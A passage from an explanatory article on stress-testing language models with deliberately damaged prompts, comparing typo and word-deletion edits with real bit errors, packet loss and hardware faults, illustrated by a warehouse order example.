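# Testing language models with damaged prompts: character errors, missing words, and the comparison with bit errors and packet loss

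## What does it mean to damage a prompt on purpose?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, from a person or another program and produces text in reply. A smaller program, the tokenizer, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words, that the model handles as single units. A small change to the letters can therefore greatly change what the model receives. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. Putting one invisible character after every letter turned the word "the" into six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters, while a person looking at the screen would see nothing odd.

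Prompts arrive damaged for ordinary reasons, such as typing mistakes, bad scans, and faults in storage or transmission. To test how a model handles such damage, researchers damage clean prompts on purpose. Each controlled change is called a perturbation. Unlike someone who collects text that is already damaged, the tester still has the original, and so knows the right answer and exactly what the damage took away. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) borrowed the term "stress test" from engineering, where it means pushing a system past its normal operating capacity to find its weak points and check that it still meets its specification.

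Suppose a warehouse system receives this order: "Send 150 units to the north depot on Friday, but not before noon." It has 13 words and 65 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. If "depot" becomes "depxot", a reader can easily restore the word. But if "150" disappears, a reader can't recover the number from the rest of the sentence. If "not" disappears, the order still reads fluently, but it now means that the units should be sent before noon.

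### The operations

Seven simple operations cover the damage that matters here. Each takes only a few lines of code.

| Operation | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a character | Pick a word and a position inside it; add a random letter there | Send 150 units to the north depxot on Friday, but not before noon. |
| Delete a character | Pick a word; remove one of its inner letters | Send 150 units to the north dept on Friday, but not before noon. |
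| Substitute a character | Pick a character; put another in its place | Send 150 units to the notth depot on Friday, but not before noon. |
| Swap neighbours | Pick two adjacent letters in a word; exchange them | Send 150 units to the north depot on Friday, but not befroe noon. |
| Shuffle a word's letters | Pick a word; reorder the letters between the first and the last | Send 150 units to the north depot on Fdairy, but not before noon. |
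| Delete random words | Pick words here and there; remove them | Send 150 to the north depot on Friday, but before noon. |
| Delete a continuous run | Pick a starting word and a length; remove everything in that stretch | Send 150 units to the north depot before noon. |

Substitution is the closest match to a bit error because it leaves the length of the text unchanged. A bit error turns a stored or transmitted 0 into a 1, or the reverse, which can change one character into another. Testers draw the new character at random or take it from a neighbouring key to imitate a typing mistake. The harm depends heavily on where the change lands. "Notth" is plainly a mistake, but a reader has no reason to doubt "Send 190 units", even if one digit has been changed. The milder form of shuffling keeps the first and last letters in place, as in the table, while the harsher form scrambles the whole word,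 so that "Friday" might become "adFriy". *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) used both forms.

It also matters whether the reader can tell that text is missing. If the tester leaves a blank in place of each lost word, the loss is an erasure. If the text closes up, as in the table, the loss is a deletion, and nothing shows where the gap was. Removing a continuous run of text is a burst loss. The burst loss in the last row removed four words, "on Friday, but not", and left a grammatical instruction to deliver before noon, with no day specified.

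### The choices that change the result

To reproduce a test, a tester needs to know which words were eligible for damage as well as which operation was used. Belinkov and Bisk swapped letters only in words of at least four letters and never moved the first or last one. In the depot order, seven of the thirteen words are eligible: "Send", "units", "north", "depot", "Friday", "before" and "noon" (though swapping the two inner letters of "noon" changes nothing). "150" and "not" are too short, so the rule protects the two words whose loss would do the most harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) sets the minimum at three characters for insertions and deletions. This makes "not" eligible, and "150" too if the code treats digits like letters. Deleting the inner character of "150" would change the order to 10 units.

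When a test deletes whole words, it matters even more which ones can be removed. Moradi and Samwald removed words at random. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, removed only filler words such as "and", "to" or "actually", to preserve the meaning. Removing filler might turn the depot order into "Send 150 units north depot Friday, but not before noon", which is still easy to follow. Unrestricted deletion could remove "150". Both tests are called word deletion, but passing the filler test shows only that a model can do without filler words.

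Testers also protect parts of the prompt from damage. Zhuo and colleagues damaged the problem and then put a clean instruction in front of it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, kept typos out of equations and mathematical expressions. This is sensible if the aim is to change how a question is written without changing its meaning. But transmission faults can hit numbers and instructions as readily as anything else, so a score from a test that protects them probably overstates how well a model would cope with such faults.

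Tests that could all fairly be described as using typos also differ in the number of edits. Moradi and Samwald made between one and four per text sample, while Belinkov and Bisk made one in every eligible word. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* selects each word with probability 0.5 and then each character in it with probability 0.5, which at face value affects about half the words and a quarter of all the characters.

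Filtering prompts after damaging them can remove the most heavily damaged ones from a test. In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) gave each operation a 30% probability and a limit of ten words, then discarded every sample whose word overlap with the original fell below 0.7. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. If *k* words of the depot order are misspelt, the two versions share 13 − *k* words out of 13 + *k*, so their similarity is 0.73 with two misspelt words and 0.63 with three. Thirty per cent of the order is about four words, but the filter would keep only versions with at most two misspelt. Singh and colleagues concluded that generative models are quite robust to common perturbations, though some of that robustness may come from the discard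 rule.

All these choices affect whether the original answer is still right after the damage. If it isn't, the test may mark a model wrong for reading the new text correctly. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare damaged samples with their originals. For character edits and a few mild word edits (repeated words, changed verb forms), 94% of samples were understandable and kept their meaning. For word deletion, synonyms, negation and changed word order taken together, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original answer, 12% made sense but needed a new answer, and 49% no longer made sense. Moradi and Samwald therefore had annotators check the samples with deletions, synonyms and negations by hand, at about a minute each, until every dataset had 200 usable samples.

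Romanou and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 99.8%. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions damaged by typos, dropped stop words (common function words such as "of" and "to"), and split or merged words. It flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer, for example because a "greater than" was broken or a missing "of" or "to" left a relation between quantities unclear. The gap between 39% and 99.8% is mostly due to the type of damage, since dropping stop words from an exam question does much less harm than dropping any word at all.

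The last choice is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The same seed gives the same damaged text each time, so another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. This does not make the test representative, because one seed may damage "the" in the depot order and another "150", and a model that handles the first version easily may be unable to handle the second. Much of this variation averages out over a few hundred prompts, but for a small test it is worth running several seeds and reporting the spread of results.

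### Ten per cent of what?

The corruption rate is the share of characters or words that a perturbation changes, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which. If each character has an independent 10% chance of damage, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. In general, a character rate of *p* damages a word of *n* characters with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

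In the depot order, a 10% character rate gives "to" a 19% chance of being damaged, "150" a 27% chance and "Friday" a 47% chance. It damages 4.3 of the order's thirteen words on average, compared with 1.3 for a 10% word rate. To damage only one five-letter word in ten, a tester would have to lower the character rate to about 2.1%.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, damaged encyclopedia text and measured how far a model's continuation drifted from its continuation of the clean text, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, replacing 5% of characters gave a drift of 0.54, and replacing 5% of words gave 0.21. Much of that gap may come from character damage hitting more words, so treating both as "5% noise" could exaggerate how much worse character damage is in itself.

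Some papers state how much of a prompt they damage without specifying whether they are counting characters or words. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines three levels of damage as 10%, 20% and 33% "of the sentence". At the lowest level, its example changes "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" to "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?" This changes three characters but damages four of the eight words, because one of the characters is the space between "is" and "the". In the paper's example of word swapping at the same level, the sentence is unchanged.

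The formula also assumes that the errors are scattered. A 10% character rate changes about five of the 51 letters and digits in the depot order, and if those five are side by side, they may erase "depot" and leave every other word intact. At the same character rate, a burst can therefore damage a quarter as many words as scattered noise does, while leaving less of each damaged word to work from.

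Testing at one damage rate gives only one measurement, and a model that holds up at 5% may collapse at 20%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticises earlier work on a common set of arithmetic problems for applying one kind of change at one intensity and reporting a single drop in performance. It applies seven families of changes to the same problems at graded intensities, which gives a curve of how performance falls.

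### The basic scores

Clean accuracy, *C*, is the share of undamaged prompts that a model answers correctly, and damaged accuracy, *D*, is the share for the damaged versions. The absolute drop is *C* − *D*, in percentage points. The relative drop is (*C* − *D*)/*C*, the fraction of clean accuracy lost. In Moradi and Samwald's test of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, inserting one character lowered the score for classifying questions from 90.4 to 77.4, an absolute drop of 13 points and a relative drop of 14%. The same absolute drop is a larger relative drop for a weaker model. A fall from 40 to 27 is also 13 points, but the relative drop is about a third.

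Where a model can score by guessing, both figures understate the harm. Naik and colleagues tested programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, so that random answers get 33%. Misspelling a word took their best system from 74.2% to 51.1%. That is a relative drop of 31%, but of the 41 points by which the system had beaten chance, it lost 23, more than half. (Whether a right answer to a damaged prompt reflects recovery of the meaning or a lucky guess takes a different kind of scoring altogether.)

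A reported drop can also reflect only the most harmful of several perturbations. Romanou and colleagues report a 6.5-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, under word-level perturbations. To get that figure, they took the drop from the most harmful word-level perturbation on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the six results. For typos alone on one of those benchmarks, a broad exam called MMLU, they report a loss of roughly 2%.

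Damaging prompts makes some right answers wrong and accidentally makes some wrong answers right, so an average score can hide how many answers changed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) notes that aggregate scores can obscure finer patterns and recommends examining them with contrastive evaluations. This is easy with damaged prompts because each one can be compared with its undamaged version. If *b* answers out of *N* go from right to wrong and *r* go from wrong to right, the absolute drop in accuracy is (*b* − *r*)/*N*, but the share of answers that switched between right and wrong is (*b* + *r*)/*N*.

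*perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM paper about a tool for altering text, describes an operation that replaces a word with a valid but wrong lookalike, such as "off" for "of". On 1,172 school science questions, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions, but changed around fifty answers on each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, roughly thirty became wrong and twenty became right. In one case, the extra "f" in "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" changed a model's answer from "wind" to "snow".

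Romanou and colleagues turn this instability into a single number. They run many variants of each question and split the total variance in correctness into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others. The other comes from the model answering the same question correctly in some variants and incorrectly in others. They calculate this second part by averaging *q*(1 − *q*) over all questions, where *q* is the fraction of a question's variants that the model answers correctly. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. A model that scores 50% by always getting the same half of the questions right has a brittleness of 0, while a model that scores 50% by getting every question right in exactly half of the variants has a brittleness of 1. For most of the openly available models in *Brittlebench* the share was about half, and for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5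 it was above a quarter. These figures are upper bounds, since each variant ran only once and some answers might have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

### Random damage and searched damage

The damage so far has fallen at random, but an attacker would choose where to put it. Chan and colleagues compared random and deliberate damage using a method called HotFlip. They picked 30% of the token positions at random. At each one, HotFlip uses the model's gradients (which measure how its error responds to small changes in the input) to list the 50 replacement tokens likely to raise the error most. It tries them all and keeps the one that raises the error most, if any does. As a control, the researchers put random tokens at the same positions.

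The searched replacements did more harm than random ones in all six models tested, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. On the larger Qwen model, the average error per token reached 9.80, against 8.61 for the random control. Because the attack was designed to raise that error, the drift in the model's continuation is a more informative measure, and there the gap was modest, at 0.62 against 0.57. These models are small and years behind the frontier, but the same reasoning applies at any size. A search that keeps only harmful edits should do at least as much damage as random edits, so a good average under random noise doesn't guarantee a good worst case. Storage faults and lost packets don't target a model's weak spots, so random damage is the right comparison for them and attack results are a poor guide.

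### From translation programs to a catalogue

Noise tests of this kind developed in machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk gave damaged German, French and Czech text to translation programs and scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Nematus, a leading German-to-English system, fell from 34.2 to 3.4 when each eligible word had two letters swapped, and to 0.3 when every word was fully scrambled. A native speaker translated a similarly scrambled passage without trouble. Naik and colleagues applied the idea to sentence reasoning the next year, and Moradi and Samwald then tested four language models on five tasks using fourteen character and word operations. Chat models brought a new difficulty, because a model answering multiple-choice questions may still pick the right option when it understands the question less well. Wang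 and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 and other models of 2023 write free answers, and used a second model to grade their helpfulness. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the highest level of misspelling lowered the grade from 60.8 to 48.2, a relative drop of 21%, while swapping words at the same nominal level lowered it by 3%.

By 2026 there were so many home-made versions of each operation that, as Tran complains, "typos" could mean different edits in different studies. The *perturber* tool is an attempt to standardise the definitions. Each call specifies one named operation and a seed, and testers can chain calls to combine operations. The order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the two gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". The catalogue holds 68 operations in eleven families, each with a proposed reason why it might change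 an answer.

| Family | Examples | Why it might change an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Text returned unchanged | Supplies the baseline |
| Word-level | Typos, dropped stop words, split or merged words | Familiar words break into rare tokens |
| Character | Lookalike letters, missing vowels, odd capitals | Text stays legible, but its characters and tokens differ |
| Formatting | Line breaks, tabs, doubled spaces | Extra tokens cut phrases apart |
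| Schema | Reordered fields in a template for machine-readable output | The order in which the model generates fields can change |
| Normalization | Other date formats, curly quotation marks | Equivalent forms have different tokens |
| Padding | Blank lines or quotation marks at both ends | Every later token changes position |
| Context | An urgent opening phrase | Frames the reply without adding to the task |
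| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the text | Same meaning, less or more familiar token patterns |
| Reasoning | Reordered premises, double negatives | Models can be sensitive to order and negation |
| Adversarial | Instructions hidden in invisible characters | People cannot see the text, but it still becomes tokens |

The reasons are hypotheses, since Tran's paper evaluates the tool and leaves it to later work to determine which mechanism does the harm. The paper does check whether the edits preserve meaning, with Llama 3.3 as the judge, which found that word-level edits did so in 74% of cases. That is well below the 99.8% in *Brittlebench*, partly because Tran's check required the two texts to mean the same, which is stricter than requiring the correct answer to survive. The check also used only six source texts.

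The catalogue's standard set consists of changes that an ordinary user might make without changing the meaning. Its word-dropping operation removes stop words but keeps negations, so it would never remove "not" from the depot order. Nothing in the set removes "150" or a run of four words. Testers still have to write their own operations for lost content and state the rules they use.

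## How closely do these edits resemble real bit errors and lost packets?

Most of the operations described so far imitate mistakes made by people and scanners. Chan and colleagues, for example, justify their character edits by pointing to typing errors and to errors in optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text. Whether the same edits also represent transmission and memory faults fairly depends on how those faults change text, which is easiest to work out from a single bit.

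### What one flipped bit does

ASCII gives each English letter, digit and punctuation mark a code that fits in one byte, or eight bits. UTF-8, the encoding that most software uses today, keeps those codes and uses two to four bytes for every other character. In both, "a" is 01100001 and "1" is 00110001. A single bit error can change either byte in eight ways.

| Bit flipped, counting from the left | "a" becomes | "1" becomes |
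|---|---|---|
| 1st | an invalid byte | an invalid byte |
| 2nd | ! | q |
| 3rd | A | a control character |
| 4th | q | ! |
| 5th | i | 9 |
| 6th | e | 5 |
| 7th | c | 3 |
| 8th | a backquote | 0 |

Flipping the first bit is a special case because every ASCII character has a 0 there. A 1 marks the byte as part of a longer character, so the flipped byte is not valid UTF-8 on its own. Depending on how the programmer set it up, software may then reject the whole text, show a replacement symbol or silently drop the byte. A bit error deletes a character only if the software drops the byte. Flipping any of the other seven bits replaces the character with a different one.

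Random substitution is still only a rough copy of a bit error. Flipping one bit can turn "a" into only four other lower-case letters, so a tester who picks randomly from the other 25 will usually pick one that a single flip couldn't produce. Substituting neighbouring keys has the same problem. On a standard English keyboard, the letters around "a" are q, w, s and z, and only q is one flip away. The misspelling "notth" in the depot order would also take two bit errors, because "r" and "t" differ in two bits. Flipping one bit of the "r" could give, for example, "nosth", "nopth" or "noRth".

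Single bit flips do the most harm in digits. Half the possible flips of "1" give another digit, so an order for 150 units can become an order for 350 with no visible sign of an error. The number "150" has 24 bits, and flipping any one of 11 of them gives a different three-digit number. Flipping a twelfth bit instead turns the final 0 into a space, which changes the order to 15 units. One flip in the space after the number turns it into a zero, so the order begins "Send 1500units".

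Sometimes a fault loses a bit instead of flipping it, but this doesn't look like a missing letter either. *Investigating the Optimal Neural Networks Parameters for Decoding*, an undergraduate dissertation (Maumela, 2010), gives small examples in which one lost or added bit shifts every bit after it. If "150 units" loses its first bit, the computer reads "150" as "bj" and a backquote, the space as "@", and each letter of "units" as an invalid byte. The rest of the message stays garbled until something restores the alignment. Changing "depot" to "dept" leaves the rest of the text readable, so it imitates a typing error rather than a lost bit.

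### From bit error rates to character rates

If each bit flips independently with probability *b*, a one-byte character is corrupted with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)^8, and a prompt of *n* such characters arrives intact with probability (1 − *b*)^(8*n*).

| Bit error rate | Characters hit | 500-character prompts arriving intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 2% |
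| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 99.6% |

At one error per 1,000 bits, more than 99% of the characters are right, but almost every prompt of ordinary length contains a mistake, with an average of four errors per 500 characters. The much shorter depot order would arrive intact 59% of the time.

Using the formula to convert character error rates back to bit error rates shows how severe the usual noise tests are. A 10% character error rate corresponds to one bit error in every 76 bits, and the default typo setting in *Brittlebench*, which changes about a quarter of all characters, corresponds to one in 28. A common design target for wired Ethernet is one error in a trillion bits, which would damage about one 500-character prompt in 250 million. Raw radio signals are far noisier, but the receiving equipment repairs or discards most of the damage before the text reaches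 any software.

### What stands between a fault and the model

When someone sends a prompt from a phone to a model in a data centre, the radio link adds spare bits that let the receiver repair many errors. Some newer designs combine these error-correcting codes with a language model. Each link along the route also attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The receiving device recalculates it and discards the packet if the two numbers differ, so one wrong bit usually means the whole packet is lost. At one uncorrected error per 1,000 bits, only about one full-sized packet in 160,000 would contain no errors, so the connection would fail long before a model received noisy text.

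The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web traffic, numbers the bytes, applies its own checksum, resends missing packets, and passes the text to the application only in the right order. Web services normally also use Transport Layer Security (TLS), an encryption protocol that attaches a cryptographic check to each block of data. If even one bit has changed, the check fails and the connection closes. Inside the server, error-correcting memory typically repairs a single flipped bit in each small group of bits and detects two.

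Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eloquent*, measured how packet loss affects a chatbot's user when these protections are in place. They connected a laptop to a phone's hotspot, left the phone in an office and walked around outside with the laptop while a script ran 30 sessions with OpenAI's ChatGPT API. In each session, the script asked the model to count to 80. The connection lost an average of 10.5% of packets with GPT-3.5-turbo and 15.8% with GPT-4. They counted any gap of more than 200 milliseconds between tokens as a stall. The 95th-percentile stall was 3,483 milliseconds with GPT-3.5-turbo, up from 377 on fast office wifi, and 2,924 milliseconds with GPT-4, up from 1,501.

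Packet loss delayed the text but did not remove any of it. In one session the display froze for almost five seconds while later packets kept arriving, because TCP held back their contents until it had recovered the missing ones. The models are long out of date, but this behaviour doesn't depend on the model. The measurements cover only replies, but prompts travel over the same kind of connection, so a poor signal should delay them too without removing any text.

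### Errors that pass the checks

Checksums miss some errors, partly because a link's checksum covers data only while it crosses that link. Switches recalculate the checksum before sending the data on, according to *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015). If faulty memory in a switch changes the text before the recalculation, the new checksum will match the damaged version.

The classic measurements of packet corruption are in Stone and Partridge's *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000). According to the conference abstract, 1 packet in 30,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links whose own checksums should have missed only 1 error in 4 billion. Stone and Partridge examined 100,000 of the failed packets and identified nearly 100 patterns or likely causes.

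TCP caught those packets, but its checksum is only 16 bits long, so random damage has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching it. Together, the two figures suggest that about one packet in two billion would get through damaged and unnoticed. A second-hand account in Levine's *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating* suggests a much higher rate. An organisation that sent its data as four-gigabyte files began verifying them and found that about 20% had arrived corrupted. If one bad packet corrupted each of those files, roughly one packet in 13 million was bad. Even at that rate, a prompt that fits in one packet would very rarely be damaged.

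Real damage also isn't random, which weakens the checksum further. TCP adds up the data in two-byte pieces, so their order doesn't affect the sum. If a faulty device swapped the third and fourth pairs of characters in the depot order, the order would read "Send50 1 units" and the checksum would still match.

One bad packet can cause errors that persist after the faulty hardware is replaced. Jones's *How Both TCP and Ethernet Checksums Fail* describes an incident at Twitter in which a switch corrupted packets. The network dropped most of them, but some apparently had valid checksums, and at least one put corrupt data into a cache, a store of frequently used data. The errors continued after engineers replaced the switch and stopped only when they cleared the cache. TLS would almost certainly have detected this kind of damage in transit, but it can't detect damage that happens before encryption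 or after decryption.

Some researchers nevertheless assume that bit errors reach the prompt. *JPPO++* (You, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a small language model on or near the user's device shortens a prompt before a radio link carries it to a larger model. The system chooses how much to shorten the prompt and how much transmission power to use. It scores each choice partly on "transmission completeness", which is the fraction of the prompt left after shortening, multiplied by (1 − the bit error probability). The paper argues that bit errors in the wireless channel directly affect the prompt, and its model of the system does not include retransmission.

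The formula treats a bit error as the loss of a small amount of the prompt. At one error per 1,000 bits, it lowers the completeness score by 0.1%, although 98% of 500-character prompts would contain at least one error. A flip that turns 150 into 350 lowers the score as much as a flip in "the". *JPPO++* simulates how to trade power against prompt length, and it offers little evidence about how flipped bits affect a model's response.

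The assumption makes more sense for images, because a slightly wrong shade in a picture may not matter much, whereas a wrong digit in an order does. In *Digital Semantic Communications*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) let each bit flip independently with a fixed probability and train a neural network to reconstruct pictures despite the flips. They acknowledge that real flips can be correlated but assume independence for simplicity. Anyone building a text link that deliberately lets errors through to save time or power would have good reason to test prompts with bit-level substitutions.

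### Lost packets and lost words

A packet usually holds far more than one word, so random word deletion does not closely model packet loss. An ordinary Ethernet packet has room for about 1,460 bytes of content after the TCP and Internet Protocol headers. That is about 240 English words, at six bytes per word including the space. The depot order would fit in one packet many times over, so losing that packet would remove the whole order.

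A 2,400-word document needs about ten packets. Losing one removes about 240 consecutive words, and the gap probably starts and ends in the middle of a word. Deleting 10% of the words at random also removes about 240, but nine out of ten gaps are only one word long, and most sentences keep most of their words. Although both tests have a word corruption rate of 10%, a model can often work out a single missing word from its neighbours, whereas a lost packet may remove a whole argument, table or set of instructions.

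Packet loss and word deletion also differ in whether the receiver can locate the gap. Protocols such as TCP number their data, so the receiving computer can identify which part is missing, which makes the loss an erasure. Word-deletion tests normally close up the text without marking the gap, which makes the loss a deletion. A program that assembles a prompt from an incomplete set of packets could mark the gap or join the pieces, and a model can use the gap's position only if the program passes it on.

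Scattered deletion resembles packet loss more closely when each packet carries little text. Li and colleagues observed packets of 50 to 80 bytes carrying a single token from Google's Bard chatbot, and ChatGPT packets of 842 bytes carrying three tokens, with formatting and other data making up most of the size. A program that read such a stream without recovering lost packets would lose a word or so at a time.

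Interleaving has a similar effect. The sender spreads neighbouring words over different packets so that one loss does not remove a continuous run. Suppose it deals the 13 words of the depot order into three packets in turn, and the second packet never arrives. The receiver gets "Send ___ units to ___ north depot ___ Friday, but ___ before noon." The missing "the" and "on" are easy to restore, but "150" and "not" are also missing. Interleaving produces small gaps, which are usually easier to fill, but it doesn't protect the most important words.

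### Why losses come in bursts

Packets also tend to go missing several in a row, for example when someone walks behind a wall or a router's queue overflows. The Gilbert–Elliott model, which Edgar Gilbert introduced in 1960 and E. O. Elliott extended in 1963, represents this with a good state, in which few or no packets go missing, and a bad state, in which many do. At each step the connection either stays in its current state or switches, with fixed probabilities.

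Li and colleagues used a version of this model to simulate an unstable connection. Each step lasts 100 milliseconds. Good periods average 1,000 milliseconds with no packet loss, and bad periods average 200 milliseconds with 90% packet loss. The connection is therefore bad one-sixth of the time, and the overall loss is 0.9 × 1/6, or 15%, close to what they had measured outside the office.

Suppose the sender transmits one packet per step and 15% of packets are lost on average. If losses are independent, the packet after a lost one also has a 15% chance of being lost. In the two-state model, that chance is 45%, because the connection has a 50% chance of still being in the bad state, where it loses 90% of packets. The probability of losing three particular packets in a row rises from 0.3% to 3%. A tester who removes packets independently would therefore produce long gaps far too rarely, even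 with the right average loss rate.

In *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, Haßlinger and Hohlfeld (2008) fitted the model to packet losses recorded in Deutsche Telekom's backbone network and concluded that simple models of this kind can capture the pattern of losses. A prompt test could use the same method with packets or blocks of words as the units, but the tester would have to decide how much text one unit holds before removing anything.

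### Where damaged text can still get through

Unmarked damage is therefore most likely to come from somewhere the network's protections don't cover, such as a link without retransmission. Live audio and some radio sensors use such links, because a late packet may be useless or the device can't receive a request to resend. The receiving program has to handle the gaps, and a simple program may join whatever arrived. With live audio, the damage reaches the model indirectly, through speech-recognition software that has to transcribe a recording with gaps.

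Computers can also damage text while handling it. A participant in the mailing-list exchange *Really End-to-end or CRC vs everything else?*, which discusses Stone and Partridge's data, listed mixed-up buffers, transposed data, truncated buffers, missing bytes or words, and bit errors. (A buffer is memory that temporarily holds data being moved.) If a buffer has room for only 44 characters, the depot order becomes "Send 150 units to the north depot on Friday," and only the trailing comma, which a 43-character buffer would also cut, suggests that a condition is missing.

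Interrupted streams have the same effect. A connection may break while one program is sending text to another, and the receiver may treat the part it has as the complete message. Researchers have traced network faults of this kind through to the text that AI agents read. Ordinary programming mistakes can do similar damage without a network fault. A program may drop the oldest part of a conversation to fit a length limit, join two blocks in the wrong order, or discard bytes that it can't decode. TLS then protects the damaged text as it would any other text, because the damage occurred before encryption.

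These faults mostly produce missing endings, missing stretches of text and misplaced blocks, rather than misspelt words. Many will also cause an error message before the prompt reaches the model, because prompts usually travel inside a structured message and missing text can break that structure. There seems to be no good public measurement of how often such damage reaches a deployed language model, so nobody can yet say what mixture of edits would represent it.

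### Faults inside the machine that runs the model

Bit errors can also occur in the hardware that runs the model, after the prompt has arrived intact. The tokenizer turns the prompt into a list of token numbers, and a flipped bit in one of those numbers replaces the entire token, often with an unrelated one. Random token replacement is the edit closest to this error. However, most of the data in use at that point consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the results of its calculations, and the key-value cache (stored intermediate values for the text it has already processed), rather than text.

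In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in the weights or calculations of three openly available models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, dating from 2023 and 2024. They used 13 sets of tasks and ran each input ten times with the fault in random places. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks that required written answers or code.

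Accuracy depended much more on which bit flipped than those averages suggest. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format in which bit 14 is the highest bit of the exponent, so flipping it can multiply a small number by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. Microsoft's Phi model scored 62.8% on a test of yes-or-no reading questions after flips at bit 14, but above 80% after flips at any other position. The key-value cache was less sensitive, with random flips lowering accuracy on a science test by 0.23 to 0.78 points, though accuracy varied widely with the layer they hit.

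Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at a lower level, into individual instructions as a graphics processor carried them out. They tested six small models, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, and ran each 4,000 times. On average, 21.7% of runs went wrong with one fault and 85.6% with eight. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much milder result of Huang and colleagues, because Chai and colleagues counted every crash and every run in which even one output token changed, whether or not the answer was still right. Many crashes happened because the fault had altered a memory address, which can't happen when a tester flips bits only in weights or calculated values.

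An agent uses a model repeatedly to take actions through other software, so a fault has more chances to do harm, but the agent also has more chances to recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran 6,814 trials and introduced a fault in more than 4,300 of them. In each trial with a fault, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped for the whole run. They chose two bits because much error-correcting memory can repair only one.

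On a set of smart-home tasks, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model from April 2026, fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Across all three sets of tasks, its output grew by 38%, almost entirely because some runs repeated a single token until they reached the length limit. On tasks with several steps, the agent never recovered from such a run. But when a fault made it write an invalid command, it still completed the task 24.4% of the time, for example by retrying when nothing had changed. A few faults produced fluent, valid commands with the wrong number or the wrong recipient.

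In the model's output, that last kind of failure could look just like the model filling in a missing part of its prompt. But the prompt was complete, so a checksum on it would detect no error, and asking the user to repeat it wouldn't help. Character and word edits can't reproduce these faults, and a model that reads misspelt text well may be no better than others at tolerating a corrupted weight.

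### Matching each edit to a fault

The table rates how closely each edit imitates a transmission or memory fault. An edit with a poor rating may still be an excellent test of typing or scanning errors.

| Edit | Fault it might stand for | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a random character | Bit error in stored or transmitted text | Fair. The length stays the same, but single flips can produce only certain characters, including capitals and punctuation. |
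| Substitute a neighbouring key | Bit error | Poor. Few neighbouring keys are one flip apart. |
| Insert or delete a character | Lost or added bit | Poor. A real one garbles everything after it. Deletion does match software that drops invalid bytes. |
| Swap or shuffle letters | Data transposed by faulty equipment | Poor. Such equipment moves bytes or blocks without regard to where words begin and end. |
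| Replace a token at random | Bit error in a stored token number | Fair, though a single flip can reach only a few of the possible tokens. |
| Delete random words | Packet loss | Poor for full packets. Better for tiny or interleaved packets, if the test marks the gaps. |
| Delete a continuous run | Packet loss without retransmission | Good if the run is as long as a packet and the test marks the gap whenever the receiving program would. |
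| Cut off the end | Truncated buffer or interrupted stream | Good. The cut should be able to fall inside a word. |
| Any edit to the prompt | Fault in weights, calculations or cached values | None. The prompt itself is undamaged. |

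## Why can damaged text be understood at all?

English text uses many more characters than it needs to convey its information. If a depot order reaches the warehouse with "Friday" spelled "Frday", the remaining letters and the rest of the order leave only one sensible reading, so the missing "i" added little information. Information theorists call this surplus "redundancy". It makes damaged text understandable, but some parts of a message have far more of it than others.

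### How predictable English is

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) measured the redundancy of English with a guessing game. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and a space. After a wrong guess, the experimenter supplied the right character, and the subject guessed the next one with all the text so far in view. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly (69%). Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

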